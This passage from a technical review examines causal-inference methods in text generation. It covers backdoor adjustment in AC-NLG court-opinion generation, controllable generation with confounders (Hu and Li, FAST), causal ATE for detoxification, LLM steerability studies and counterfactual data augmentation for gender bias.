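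Annotators did not rate the oversampled PGN, so nobody knows whether its opinions correctly refused more claims. They also did not rate the single-decoder version, the version without claim-aware attention, or the oversampled AC-NLG. The rise from 1.78 to 3.24 could therefore come from the decoders, from the encoder's attention to the claims, or partly from AC-NLG's larger size (49 million parameters against PGN's 31 million).

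### Right outcome, wrong ruling

A program can get the outcome label right and still write the wrong judgment. In one of the paper's examples, the plaintiff demanded $28,000. The court found two loans of $10,000 each, awarded $20,000 and refused the interest. AC-NLG also refused the interest, which was the right outcome, but it awarded only $10,000. In another example, the plaintiff wanted overdue interest at 2.4% a month. The court refused that rate and set 5.6% a year, but AC-NLG refused the interest altogether.

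In the $495,000 case, AC-NLG generated an opinion that correctly rejected the claim against C, but on the grounds that C was not liable as a guarantor. Neither the claims nor the facts mention a guarantee. Guarantors are common in lending disputes, so the program probably filled in a role that second defendants often have. That would be a spurious correlation, and separating the training cases by outcome does not remove it.

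### What the formula would actually write

Suppose the facts of a case leave only a 10% chance that the court accepts every claim. The adjusted formula doesn't use this information. It gives the supportive opinion a weight of 0.76, because 76% of all cases were supported. The same happens with every other case:

| Chance of full support, given this case | Weight of the supportive opinion: ordinary formula | Backdoor formula | AC-NLG |
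|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1 |

The predictor takes the claims and facts of the case as input, so it estimates P(j | I), the factor that the adjustment was supposed to replace. AC-NLG then rounds this estimate to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues write that they use the predictor to approximate P(j), but they could have done that without a predictor by counting the supported cases in the training data.

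Following the formula would have been a mistake, because a program that chose its outcome at random with these weights would write a fully supportive opinion in 76% of the non-supported cases. It would match the real outcome in about 63.5% of all cases (0.76² + 0.24²), whereas AC-NLG's predictor would match it in about 90%, based on its reported recall.

### Is the judgment a confounder?

D(J) cannot act as a confounder in the diagram, because it describes the whole archive and so has the same value for every case, and a constant cannot make two other things correlate. The formula replaces D(J) with j, the judgment in an individual case. This does vary, but it would be a confounder only if it influenced both the facts and the court's view.

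Courts are usually understood to work the other way, with the facts leading to the judgment and the judgment determining what the opinion says. This makes the judgment a mediator. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) defines the backdoor criterion as ruling out adjustment for any variable that the input affects, and the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives similar advice as a general rule. Adjusting for the judgment blocks the path through which the facts should affect the opinion, as averaging over topics did with mood and coffee.

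A better defence of the diagram, which Wu and colleagues do not make, is that the judge may write the facts to fit a decision already made. As at the European Court of Human Rights, the facts are usually final only when the judge reaches a judgment, according to *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024). Some of the lending records look as if the facts followed the decision. In one, the facts section lists no loan date or repayment terms, and mostly explains that the court accepts the plaintiff's account. If the court first decided to believe the plaintiff and then wrote both the facts and the opinion to match, the judgment is a common cause of both.

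Even then, the formula's result is useless to a judge, who wants a draft that fits the case. If the judgment comes first, editing the facts section afterwards would not change it, so the plaintiff wins 76% of the time whatever facts are set by hand. That result is correct under this diagram, but the ordinary P(V | I) is the right target for drafting, provided the facts resemble those the program will receive when judges use it.

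The decision to sue is the most plausible part of the diagram as a claim about the world, but it describes selection, because the archive contains only disputes that somebody took to court. As with the film site, such selection can create a false association without any common cause (*A Survey of Learning Causality with Data*, 2018). For example, a lender with poor paperwork might sue only if she has a good witness. Poor paperwork and good witnesses would then go together among the filed cases, and the archive would understate how much paperwork matters. Correcting this requires some information about the disputes that never reached a court, so averaging over the outcomes of filed cases is not enough.

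A tool that drafts opinions only for filed cases may not need the correction. Its cases are selected the same way when judges use it as they were in training, so 76% is a reasonable starting estimate before anyone reads the file. The remaining problem is class imbalance, which the generator handles badly.

### The case for separate decoders

Wu and colleagues also describe their decoders as "backdoor-inspired", a weaker claim that is easier to defend. The formula requires a separate P(V | I, j) for each outcome, and the two decoders provide it. With a single decoder, opinions accepting everything outnumber the rest three to one, so the network can reduce its errors most by learning to write those well. A decoder trained only on non-supported cases avoids this bias toward the majority. The annotators' scores are consistent with this explanation.

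The design does not depend on causal inference, though. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AC-NLG "looks like SHAPED", an earlier system for adapting the style of a text that also combined several decoders with a classifier, but they maintain that the two differ in motivation and mechanism. A natural alternative would be a single decoder that receives the predicted outcome as an extra input, which could learn about loans and repayment from all the cases. The paper does not compare AC-NLG with such a decoder.

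Separate decoders also make the predictor's mistakes more serious. The second decoder was trained only on opinions that refuse something, so it will tend to produce a refusal even when the court accepted every claim. Given the archive's mix of outcomes, the reported recall implies that about 3 cases in 100 would wrongly go to this decoder. Another 6 or 7 would get an opinion accepting every claim when the court had refused at least one. The reasons given in these mistaken drafts would be as fluent as those in correct ones.

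The reasons also have no influence on the decision, because AC-NLG's predictor does not take the opinions it selects between as input. Yet Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier generator for criminal cases because it started from a known charge, whereas a court should work out its reasons before it reaches a judgment. They say that judges must proofread the drafts, and they leave bias by gender or race to future work.

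### Court's view generators since 2020

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers, returned to the lending data in *Enhancing Court View Generation with Knowledge Injection and Guidance*, keeping 41,693 cases after filtering by length. They aimed to make the opinion address every claim and no longer tried to correct for outcome. Their method, KIG, uses keywords to sort claims into four types: the loan itself, interest, spouses' joint debts, and guarantees. It keeps the language model GPT-2 fixed and trains a small additional network that gives it information about these types. While GPT-2 writes, a classifier rescores the ten most likely next words by whether the text responds to the plaintiff's actual claims. This guidance is weak at first and grows stronger after about 50 words or word pieces.

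| | ROUGE-L | Claim types addressed (macro-F1) | Fit with the claims, human score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-NLG | 59.97 | 66.03 | 2.52 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no extra training | 32.46 | 64.76 | 3.82 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 68.48 | 75.91 | 3.87 |
| KIG | 71.11 | 87.78 | 4.02 |

Fine-tuned GPT-2 has no debiasing component, yet it beat AC-NLG on every measure. Pretraining on a large amount of general text seems to have mattered more here than AC-NLG's special design. KIG's advantage over GPT-2 is large on the automatic measure of claims addressed but small in the human scores. This may be partly because the automatic measure relies on a classifier of claim types, and KIG uses a similar classifier to guide generation.

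None of these figures measures whether the decisions were right. An opinion addresses the interest claim whether it grants or refuses interest, so a program that accepted every claim could do well on Li and colleagues' automatic measure. They list the average number of claims per case, but not the share of supported cases left after filtering or the scores by outcome.

One of their examples shows a clear spurious correlation. David borrowed 30,000 yuan and Tommy signed as his guarantor. BART, another pre-trained model they tested, wrote that David and Tommy were married and should share the debt, presumably because the second defendant in many lending cases is the borrower's spouse. The lender won either way, so even a breakdown by outcome would not have revealed this error.

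Most other recent work is on criminal cases, where "supported" and "non-supported" have no direct equivalent. The comparable danger is that a generator favours common charges over rare ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Court View Generation*, come closest to measuring this. They gave GPT-3.5 two similar past cases, the text of relevant laws, and explanations of easily confused charges. For prison terms, the model extracted the relevant details from the facts, and a program used official penalty rules to calculate the sentence.

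On cases from 2022, a conventional classifier trained on 79,169 cases scored 92.5 when every case was weighted equally and 81.6 when every charge was, because it did worse on rare charges. GPT-3.5 with the added material scored 90.1 and 88.4, so it was slightly worse overall but much more even across charges, without any causal adjustment. Its example cases came from a collection with a roughly uniform mix of charges, which may have contributed to this evenness. The prison terms it calculated were within 25% of the real ones in only 44% of the 2022 cases.

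Hou and Zeng (2025), in *ShiZhi*, fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on more than 110,000 criminal cases. They counted a charge as correct if it appeared in the generated opinion, which gave an accuracy of 86.48%. They also report a macro-F1 of 92.75. A macro-F1 should expose neglect of the rare charges, but this one is only the accuracy in another form. If a is the accuracy, then

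2a / (1 + a) = 2 × 0.8648 / 1.8648 = 0.9275

This F1 score comes from treating all cases as a single class with no false positives. It contains no information about individual charges.

The same conversion appears in *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on three sets of criminal cases. On one set, the best model had an accuracy of 93.53% and a reported macro-F1 of 96.66, which is again 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy. The paper puts this 36% above an older system's score of 71.2, taken from earlier work. The older system's accuracy was 90.6%, which the same conversion would have turned into 95.1, so the two reported scores measure different things and most of the claimed improvement disappears.

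Hou, Hao and colleagues cite AC-NLG but do not include it in their comparison. They test whether a model should write its reasons before naming the charge, as Wu and colleagues thought a court should. Writing the opinion first tended to help models with up to 1 billion parameters and to make larger ones less accurate. Even their largest models are tiny by current standards, so this result may not hold for the systems a court would consider today.

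In *One Law, Many Languages*, Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023) assembled 404,000 Swiss rulings in German, French and Italian for court's view generation. They found the results underwhelming and "rather arbitrary".

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test on Chinese civil cases. Language models played the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant through five stages of a trial, and Kimi then compared each of 100 generated judgments with the real one. Compared with writing the judgment directly from the facts, simulating the trial raised agreement with the real conclusion from 4.86 to 5.15 when DeepSeek was the judge and from 5.15 to 5.46 with GLM. With Kimi as the judge, agreement fell from 5.31 to 5.25, even though Kimi also did the scoring.

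The evaluation has separate scores for who is liable, for how much, and on which claims, so it could detect an award of $10,000 that should have been $20,000. Amounts received the lowest scores in every configuration. But the main results are averages over all 100 cases, so they would not show whether a model that granted nearly every claim lost most of its points on cases where the plaintiff should have been refused something.

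## Controlling one property of a text without its usual company

AC-NLG had to infer from the facts which kind of opinion to write. In controllable text generation, the user specifies the property directly, for example by asking for a positive review or a short headline. The generator can still fail in two ways. It may add whatever usually accompanied the property in the training data, so that every positive review is about a restaurant. Or the rest of the input may override the request, so that the user asks for a short headline but gets a long one because articles of that kind usually have long headlines.

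### A hidden confounder with a few labels

Backdoor adjustment in the café example required a record of the venue for every review. Hu and Li tried to manage with far less. Their structural causal model has four variables: the requested attribute a, the text x, a hidden confounder z and a proxy c. The confounder stands for everything that influences both sentiment and wording, such as a restaurant's popularity or a customer's tastes, which nobody records. The proxy is something measurable that depends on z, such as the type of food, and they assume that labels for it exist for only 1–5% of the examples. The model factors as

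p(x, a, z, c) = p(z) · p(a | z) · p(c | z) · p(x | a, z)

Here z is a list of numbers. An encoder estimates it from a text, its attribute a and the proxy label, using a dummy value when the label is missing. A decoder then generates text from a and z. The encoder and decoder are both versions of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

To write a new positive review, the program draws z from its overall distribution p(z) and passes it to the decoder along with "positive". It uses p(z) because the user's request is an intervention on sentiment and carries no information about z. An ordinary generator in effect draws z from p(z | a), its distribution among positive reviews. Because p(z) has no simple formula, Hu and Li train a small extra network to produce values of z distributed like those the encoder assigned to all the training texts, both positive and negative.

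Rewriting an existing text is a counterfactual problem. To turn a happy restaurant review into an unhappy one, the program follows the usual three steps:

1. *Abduction*: the encoder estimates z from the review as it stands.
2. *Action*: the program changes a from positive to negative.
3. *Prediction*: the decoder writes a new review from the new a and the old z.

If z has captured the venue and the writer's habits, the new review will complain about the same restaurant in a similar style.

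The basic training objective is that of a variational autoencoder. It rewards the program for reconstructing each text from a and z, and for predicting a and c from z, while keeping the values of z close to a standard bell curve. This alone does not make the decoder obey a, so Hu and Li also have the program rewrite each training text with the opposite attribute and add three objectives for the result:

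- A separate classifier should recognise the new attribute in the rewritten text.
- Encoding the rewritten text should give the same z as before.
- That z should still predict the proxy label, where there is one.

The classifier also learned from the skewed data. The sentiment classifier was right on only 83% of a balanced test set, presumably because it had partly learned to treat restaurants as a sign of positive sentiment. The last two objectives are meant to counteract this.

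### Reviews and biographies

For the first experiment, Hu and Li selected Yelp reviews so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the others were negative. Of the 510,000 training reviews, 10,000 had a category label, and 1,000 of those went against the pattern. The second experiment used online biographies, with gender as the requested attribute and occupation as the confounder. Hu and Li merged the occupations into two groups, one with nurses, dietitians and paralegals and the other with rappers, DJs and surgeons, and 95% of the women's biographies came from the first group. Of the 43,000 training biographies, 3,000 had an occupation label (about 7%, slightly above the stated range), and 150 of those went against the pattern. All texts were at most 20 words or word pieces long.

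Control accuracy is the percentage of generated texts with the requested attribute. Bias is the percentage in the category that usually goes with that attribute, so 50 means no association. Both figures come from classifiers trained on larger, unskewed data.

| | Control, reviews | Bias, reviews | Control, biographies | Bias, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 79.1 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 84.7 |
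| Ordinary generator, also given category labels (mostly estimated) | 80.3 | 78.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 |
| Causal model without the last two objectives | 91.1 | 89.2 | 97.3 | 70.1 |
| Full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 99.2 | 62.4 |

Human raters read 100 sentences per model and confirmed the improvement. Compared with the generator in the second row, the full model lowered bias from 73 to 56 for reviews and from 82 to 60 for biographies. The biographies became less fluent by an automatic measure (perplexity rose from 18.5 to 32.0, where lower is better), but the raters' fluency score fell only from 4.43 to 4.25 out of 5.

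The version in the third row has the same causal diagram, yet its reviews were more biased than those of the ordinary generator. The cause is probably the skewed classifier, which would reward a "positive" text for being about a restaurant. Backdoor adjustment can remove an association with the venue only if z contains the venue and the decoder takes it from z, and in this experiment that required the last two objectives. For reviews, 12 of the 17 points gained in control were already present in the third row, so they probably come from training against a classifier, which earlier non-causal systems also did.

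When rewriting the skewed reviews, the full model achieved the requested sentiment 77.0% of the time, while two earlier methods achieved it 44.1% and 35.3% of the time because they often returned the sentence unchanged. But the full model's rewrites scored only 42.3 out of 100 for overlap with the original sentences (BLEU), compared with 57.3 when Hu and Li trained and tested it on unskewed restaurant reviews. The data may explain some of the difference, but a rewrite of a short sentence that scores 42.3 has usually changed more than the sentiment.

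### What pins down the hidden variable

An effect is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Hu and Li criticize earlier text generators of this type for lacking a proxy, which leaves the causal effects unidentifiable, but they do not prove that adding one makes the effects identifiable.

Their approach builds on *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017), which introduced a similar autoencoder, CEVAE, for estimating treatment effects. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) reports that CEVAE could not reliably recover the hidden confounder even from fairly simple synthetic data. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) accepts a z that doesn't match the true confounder, as long as the estimated effect is correct. That depends on assumptions about how the data arose, and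 a model can produce a unique estimate that is still wrong.

The 98% of reviews without a category label are harder to handle, because the training objectives do not separate features that influence sentiment from features that sentiment influences. If customers write about the waiting time because they are unhappy, the encoder may store "waiting time" in z. The second objective then holds it fixed during a rewrite, so the happy version of the review is still about the wait. This is the mediator error from the example with drinks and service.

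Hu and Li measured bias only for the confounder that had labels, so their experiments don't show whether the method removes a confounder that nobody labelled. It is also easy to tell from a review's words whether it concerns a restaurant, so 10,000 labels help a lot. A restaurant's popularity is harder to infer from the text. The results support the narrower claim that a small number of labels can be enough to weaken a known association.

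Another problem with the diagram is that, for the biographies, the arrow from z to a means that occupation influences gender, when any influence presumably runs the other way. Occupation would then be a mediator, and averaging over it would block a real path from gender to text. Someone who asks for a woman's biography may well want that path blocked, because they specified the gender and not the job. But blocking it is a choice about what gender should affect in the text, and calling occupation a confounder hides that choice.

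### Reweighting instead of modelling

Hu and Li also suggest a way to correct an existing generator, which they did not test. The backdoor formula can be rewritten as

p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a) · p(z | x, a) · p(a) / p(a | z)

The *propensity score*, p(a | z), is the probability that a case with this z has the attribute a. Dividing by it gives more weight to unusual combinations. In the café example, half of all reviews are positive, including 80% of café reviews and 20% of bar reviews. A positive café review therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a positive bar review gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 32 positive café reviews that mention coffee now count as 20, and the single positive bar review that does counts as 2.5. The total is 22.5 out of 50, or 0.45, the same answer as before.

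### Long-headline articles

In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) applied this weighting to control codes, which are labels placed in front of the input, such as "short" or "long" in front of a news article that needs a headline. They trained the language model BART on 88,596 articles, counting headlines of more than 55 characters as "long", and then asked it for both a short and a long headline for each test article. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when that matched the length of the real headline, and 64.1% of the time when it did not.

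An article partly predicts the length of its headline. A classifier given only the article predicted the length of the real headline correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles had slightly longer headlines. "Petfinder" and "saildrone" were associated with short headlines, and "usa today" with long ones.

Chai and colleagues describe this association as a possible backdoor path that confounds what the generator learns about the code. This diagnosis is not quite right, because they derived each training code from the length of the headline, so the code is always correct in the training data. A generator that had learned p(headline | article, code) perfectly would produce headlines that match the code, whatever length the article suggested. By contrast, even a perfect model of the skewed reviews would reproduce the link between praise and restaurants.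 The headline system fails because it learns the distribution imperfectly. The article and the code usually indicate the same length, the network relies on both, and it has seen too few cases in which they conflict. Both proposed remedies add such cases to the training data.

The first is *resampling by inverse propensity score*. A classifier estimates w, the probability that an article like this one has a headline of the observed length. The program then draws training examples with replacement, in proportion to 1/w. Suppose that four of five similar articles have long headlines and one has a short headline. The four each have w = 0.8 and a weight of 1.25, for a total of 5. The other has w = 0.2 and a weight of 5, so the program is equally likely to draw either length for this kind of article.

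The second remedy, FAST (feedback-aware self-training), creates the missing examples instead of repeating the rare ones:

1. Train a generator with control codes in the usual way.
2. For each training article, have it write a headline of the length that the real one does not have.
3. Use a classifier, or for headlines simply a character count, to discard the attempts that do not have the requested property.
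4. Add the rest to the training data and train again.

Chai and colleagues tested both remedies on two further tasks. One was to write the next sentence of a meta-review (a summary of the referees' opinions of a conference paper), with nine possible purposes such as "strength" or "weakness". The other was to write search advertisements from web pages, with nine kinds of appeal such as "price" or "location". The ordinary system again obeyed non-matching codes less often than matching ones, at 75% versus 90% in meta-reviews and 65% versus 76% in advertisements. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of training examples whose attribute a classifier could predict from the context alone. The other rows give the percentage of outputs that obeyed the code.

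| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from context: random guessing | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Predictable from context: original data | 80 | 60 | 45 |
| Predictable from context: resampled | 52 | 18 | 11 |
| Predictable from context: FAST | 59 | 15 | 24 |
| Code obeyed: ordinary system | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Code obeyed: resampled | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Code obeyed: FAST | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |

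If step 3 discarded nothing, each article would appear once with a short headline and once with a long one, so the article would not predict the headline's length. The figure for FAST is 59% instead of 50% because the filter removed 38% of the generated headlines. The drop from 80% may overstate how much of the association was removed, since Chai and colleagues seem to have applied one classifier to all three datasets. Training a new classifier on the altered data would be a stricter test. In the human rights cases, a retrained classifier relied on other cues and scored as well as before.

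Resampling removed more of the association than FAST did in headlines and advertisements, but it improved control much less. One reason is that the generator trains repeatedly on the same rare examples and may memorise them. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines using the same weights but without repeating any, control accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, about twice the gain from resampling with repetition. Mislabelled examples also weaken resampling, because they look like rare combinations and so get high weights. Part of FAST's advantage may come from training on more text. Adding the same amount of generated text in the original proportions would have shown how much the balance contributes.

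Without the filter, the share of headlines whose length matched their code fell to 73%, lower than with the ordinary system, because more than a third of the new examples had the wrong length for their code. In the advertising task, the same classifier both filtered the training examples and graded the results, which favours FAST. Human judges, who assigned the categories themselves, found a smaller improvement, from 52.1% to 58.4%.

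FAST also assumes that every attribute suits every context. This is reasonable for headline length. When asked for a short headline for an article about a Los Angeles earthquake warning app, the ordinary system exceeded the limit, while FAST produced "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite". But one purpose in the meta-review task is to describe how the authors responded to criticism, and some inputs contain no such response. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the generator to write that sentence anyway may produce something untrue. In such cases, the association between context and attribute was useful information.

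### Words that keep bad company

Associations also cause trouble when the aim is to keep a property out of the text. Detoxifying a language model requires a measure of toxicity. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often occur in toxic sentences because people write toxic things about these groups. If the measure counts the words themselves as toxic, the detoxified model learns to avoid mentioning the groups.

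Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, propose scoring a word by what happens when another word takes its place. ATE stands for average treatment effect, the usual name for the average difference an intervention makes. Let f(s) be a classifier's estimate that sentence s is toxic, and s′ the same sentence with the word w replaced by a plausible alternative w′ from a language model. Then

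ATE(w) = average over sentences s containing w of [ f(s) − average over w′ of f(s′) ]

*CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example sentence "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for the name of a group. The classifier gives this sentence a score of 0.92. Replacing the group name with "Gender2" or "Many" lowers the score to 0.88 on average, so the name's effect in this sentence is 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" instead gives a score of 0.05, so the effect of "stupid" is 0.87.

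Madhavan and Wadhawan also prove that the score of an innocent word w cannot exceed 0.25. The proof covers one simple scorer, which scores each word by the share of its sentences that are labelled toxic, and each sentence by its highest-scoring word. It assumes that the word replacing w scores lower than the highest-scoring remaining word, and that every toxic sentence containing w has another word that scores higher than w.

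Suppose "Muslim" occurs in 100 sentences, 60 of them toxic, so that its own score is p = 0.6. In the 60 toxic sentences another word is worse, and replacing "Muslim" changes nothing. In the other 40, the replacement can lower the sentence's score by at most 0.6. The average effect is therefore at most 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In general,

ATE(w) ≤ (1 − p) · p ≤ 0.25

since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

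The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which amounts to saying that w is never the word that makes a sentence toxic. The theorem does not determine which words satisfy this assumption. An insult that always appears beside a worse one also satisfies it and gets a low score, so a low score does not show that a word is harmless. If two equally bad insults share a sentence, replacing either one leaves the worst-word score unchanged, so both get an effect of zero.

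When the experiments used other classifiers instead of the simple scorer, the replacement method still kept the scores for group names below 0.25. On one dataset, a naive Bayes classifier, which works from word frequencies, scored "Black" at 0.510, and the replacement method reduced this to 0.047. With a classifier based on decision trees, the score for "gay" fell from 0.653 to 0.204. The neural networks already scored most group names at 0.000, and the method sometimes raised the score, as with "African", which rose to 0.160 in one network. These tests all concern classifiers, and the paper generates no text.

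For CFL, Madhavan and colleagues stored each word's score in a table, took the sum or the maximum as a sentence's score, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and a similar model, OPT, to avoid generating high-scoring sentences. They had each model complete each of 100,000 prompts 25 times. The chance that OPT produced at least one toxic completion fell from 23.7% to 12.0% for harmless prompts but stayed at 96.6% for toxic ones. The fine-tuned models also lost less of their ability to predict sentences about protected groups than earlier detoxified models had.

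Replacing a word intervenes only on the input of a classifier. The score shows how much the word changes the classifier's estimate, and the classifier may be wrong about how people would read the sentence. If it scores the names of all groups too high by the same amount, swapping one name for another will not reveal the error. A fixed table of word scores also cannot detect an insult made only of ordinary words.

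### Asking in plain words

Since about 2023, people have mostly controlled text by telling a large language model in ordinary language what they want. The older specialised systems were weaker than their own papers suggested. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested 12 systems in the same way, grading each property with three classifiers instead of one, and most results were worse than those first reported. They did not test Hu and Li's model or FAST.

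Large models are much better at meeting a simple request. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes a test in which models summarised 100 research papers in a requested number of words, from 100 to 1,000. Larger models generally came closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest. Unlike the headline test, this test does not compare papers that would usually get a long summary with papers that would usually get a short one.

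In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison. They asked models to rewrite texts while changing one or more of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They measured each property from 0 to 1 with fixed formulas rather than a classifier, and defined the error as the distance between the requested and actual combinations of values.

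Both failures described at the start of this section appeared. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the request followed the usual pattern (for example, harder and more formal) and 0.535 when it went against it (harder but less formal). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study had the same difficulty. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but made almost as many unrequested changes. Telling a smaller Llama model not to change anything else hardly helped.

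Further training worked better. Chang and colleagues rewarded this smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, for coming close to the requested difficulty and formality, and its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. They also report that the difference in side effects between usual and unusual requests almost disappeared, from 0.114 to 0.005, but this was mostly because side effects on usual requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on unusual requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. The earlier figures may make the untrained model look better than it was, though, because it sometimes avoided side effects by copying the text unchanged.

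It is less certain that these models fail for the same reason as the headline generator. Chai and colleagues could show the association in their own training data, but Chang and colleagues had no access to the models' training data. In a small check, the association between properties in the source texts often had the opposite sign from the association in the changes that the instructions could not explain, so the models were not simply copying the pattern in the source texts. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

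Other recent work suggests the same. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) finds that models follow conventional instructions much better than instructions, such as a ban on bullet points, that go against their training habits. *C³TG* (2025), which steers a large model with several small ones, still lists interference between attributes as an unsolved problem.

The link between gender and occupation also persists in generated text. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B gave the occupation of software engineer to 44% of the men it was asked to describe, but to only 10% of the women. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports the link from occupation to gender for 22 models, nearly all of which overused "she" for occupations stereotyped as female and mostly wrote "he" for those stereotyped as male.

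Resampling and FAST would be hard to apply here, because both require locating the association in the training data. Gadhia and colleagues looked for it in the 2.1 million examples used for the first stage of OLMo 3's later training. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared mainly with men, so balancing the occupations would have meant adding women. These counts do not explain why the model wrote about so many more women after this stage.

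## Counterfactual data augmentation

Balancing the occupations in OLMo 3's training data would first require someone to find out which ones are skewed. *Counterfactual data augmentation* skips that search. Its users name one feature, such as gender, and add a copy of every example with the feature changed. Each sentence about a female nurse gains a twin about a male nurse, and the same happens for engineers, whichever way each occupation leaned before. The procedure has four steps:

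1. Choose a feature to change.
2. Write a copy of each training example in which this feature has a different value and everything else stays the same.
3. Keep the example's label or flip it, depending on whether the feature should affect it.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. One trains only on the counterfactual copies, and the other swaps words in some of the originals at random instead of adding copies.

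A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text rather than a separate label, so it learns to imitate each counterfactual copy, including any mistakes in it.

### Keeping the label or flipping it

Two methods share the name counterfactual data augmentation, and they differ at step 3. In the first, the changed feature should not affect the label, so the copy keeps the original label. For example, a program that identifies occupations should output "nurse" for both "she works on a hospital ward" and "he works on a hospital ward", and training on the pair teaches it to ignore gender. In the second, the change should reverse the label, so the copy gets the opposite one, and training on the pair teaches the program to ignore everything that stayed the same. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the first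 method as a way to correct too much sensitivity to a change and the second as a way to correct too little.

In the best-known example of the second kind, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The final training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one revised copy of each. The table gives accuracy for a simple linear classifier and for BERT, a pre-trained language model.

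| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised copies | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier had learned that words like "horror" signal a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive review of a horror film. With both versions in the training data, "horror" appears equally often under each label and no longer predicts the label.

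The revised reviews, however, reverse the link between genre and rating, so a classifier that relies on "horror" loses more accuracy on them than it would on ordinary new reviews. Results on unrelated data are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on the mixed data gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

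FAST, from the previous section, applies the same idea to a generator by changing the control code and writing a new headline to match. The rest of this section mostly covers the first kind of copy, because researchers who want to reduce social bias usually swap a protected attribute and leave everything else unchanged.

### One sentence through a word list

The simplest way to swap gender is to replace words from a list of pairs. Suppose the list contains she/he and her/his, and the training data include this sentence:

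*During her pregnancy, Laura taught herself to code, and a book about Ada Lovelace inspired her.*

The program returns:

*During his pregnancy, Laura taught herself to code, and a book about Ada Lovelace inspired his.*

A fixed list of word swaps mishandles "her", which corresponds to "his" before a noun and to "him" elsewhere. Pairing "her" with "his" gives the wrong word wherever no noun follows, while a list that uses "him" turns "during her pregnancy" into "during him pregnancy". A program that first identifies the grammatical role of each word can choose correctly.

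Swapping gendered words using a list leaves any word missing from the list unchanged. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) describe a published list that lacked "herself", so a biography of Laura became one of Anthony, who had discovered programming "after teaching herself some Python". Words with two meanings can also be swapped when they should be left unchanged. The same list turned another person's Bachelor and Masters degree into a "Spinster and Mistresses" degree.

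In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) set out criteria for better word lists. Each word should refer unambiguously to one group. A list should include counterparts and plurals but leave out words merely associated with a group, such as "nurse" for women. They also exclude names, since a name like Jordan can belong to a man or a woman.

Swapping the gendered words in a sentence about Laura without changing her name produces a sentence about a man called Laura. According to Tokpo and Calders, earlier researchers skipped sentences with names, replaced names with neutral markers, or matched each female first name with a male one. Skipping removes much of the text about real people, markers make the text less natural, and matched names turn real people into invented ones.

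A list of word swaps cannot turn a pregnant woman into a plausible male patient. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, excludes 22 case descriptions involving pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints from its gender swaps, which leaves 9,346 pairs. This is sensible, but the swaps then provide no evidence about these patients.

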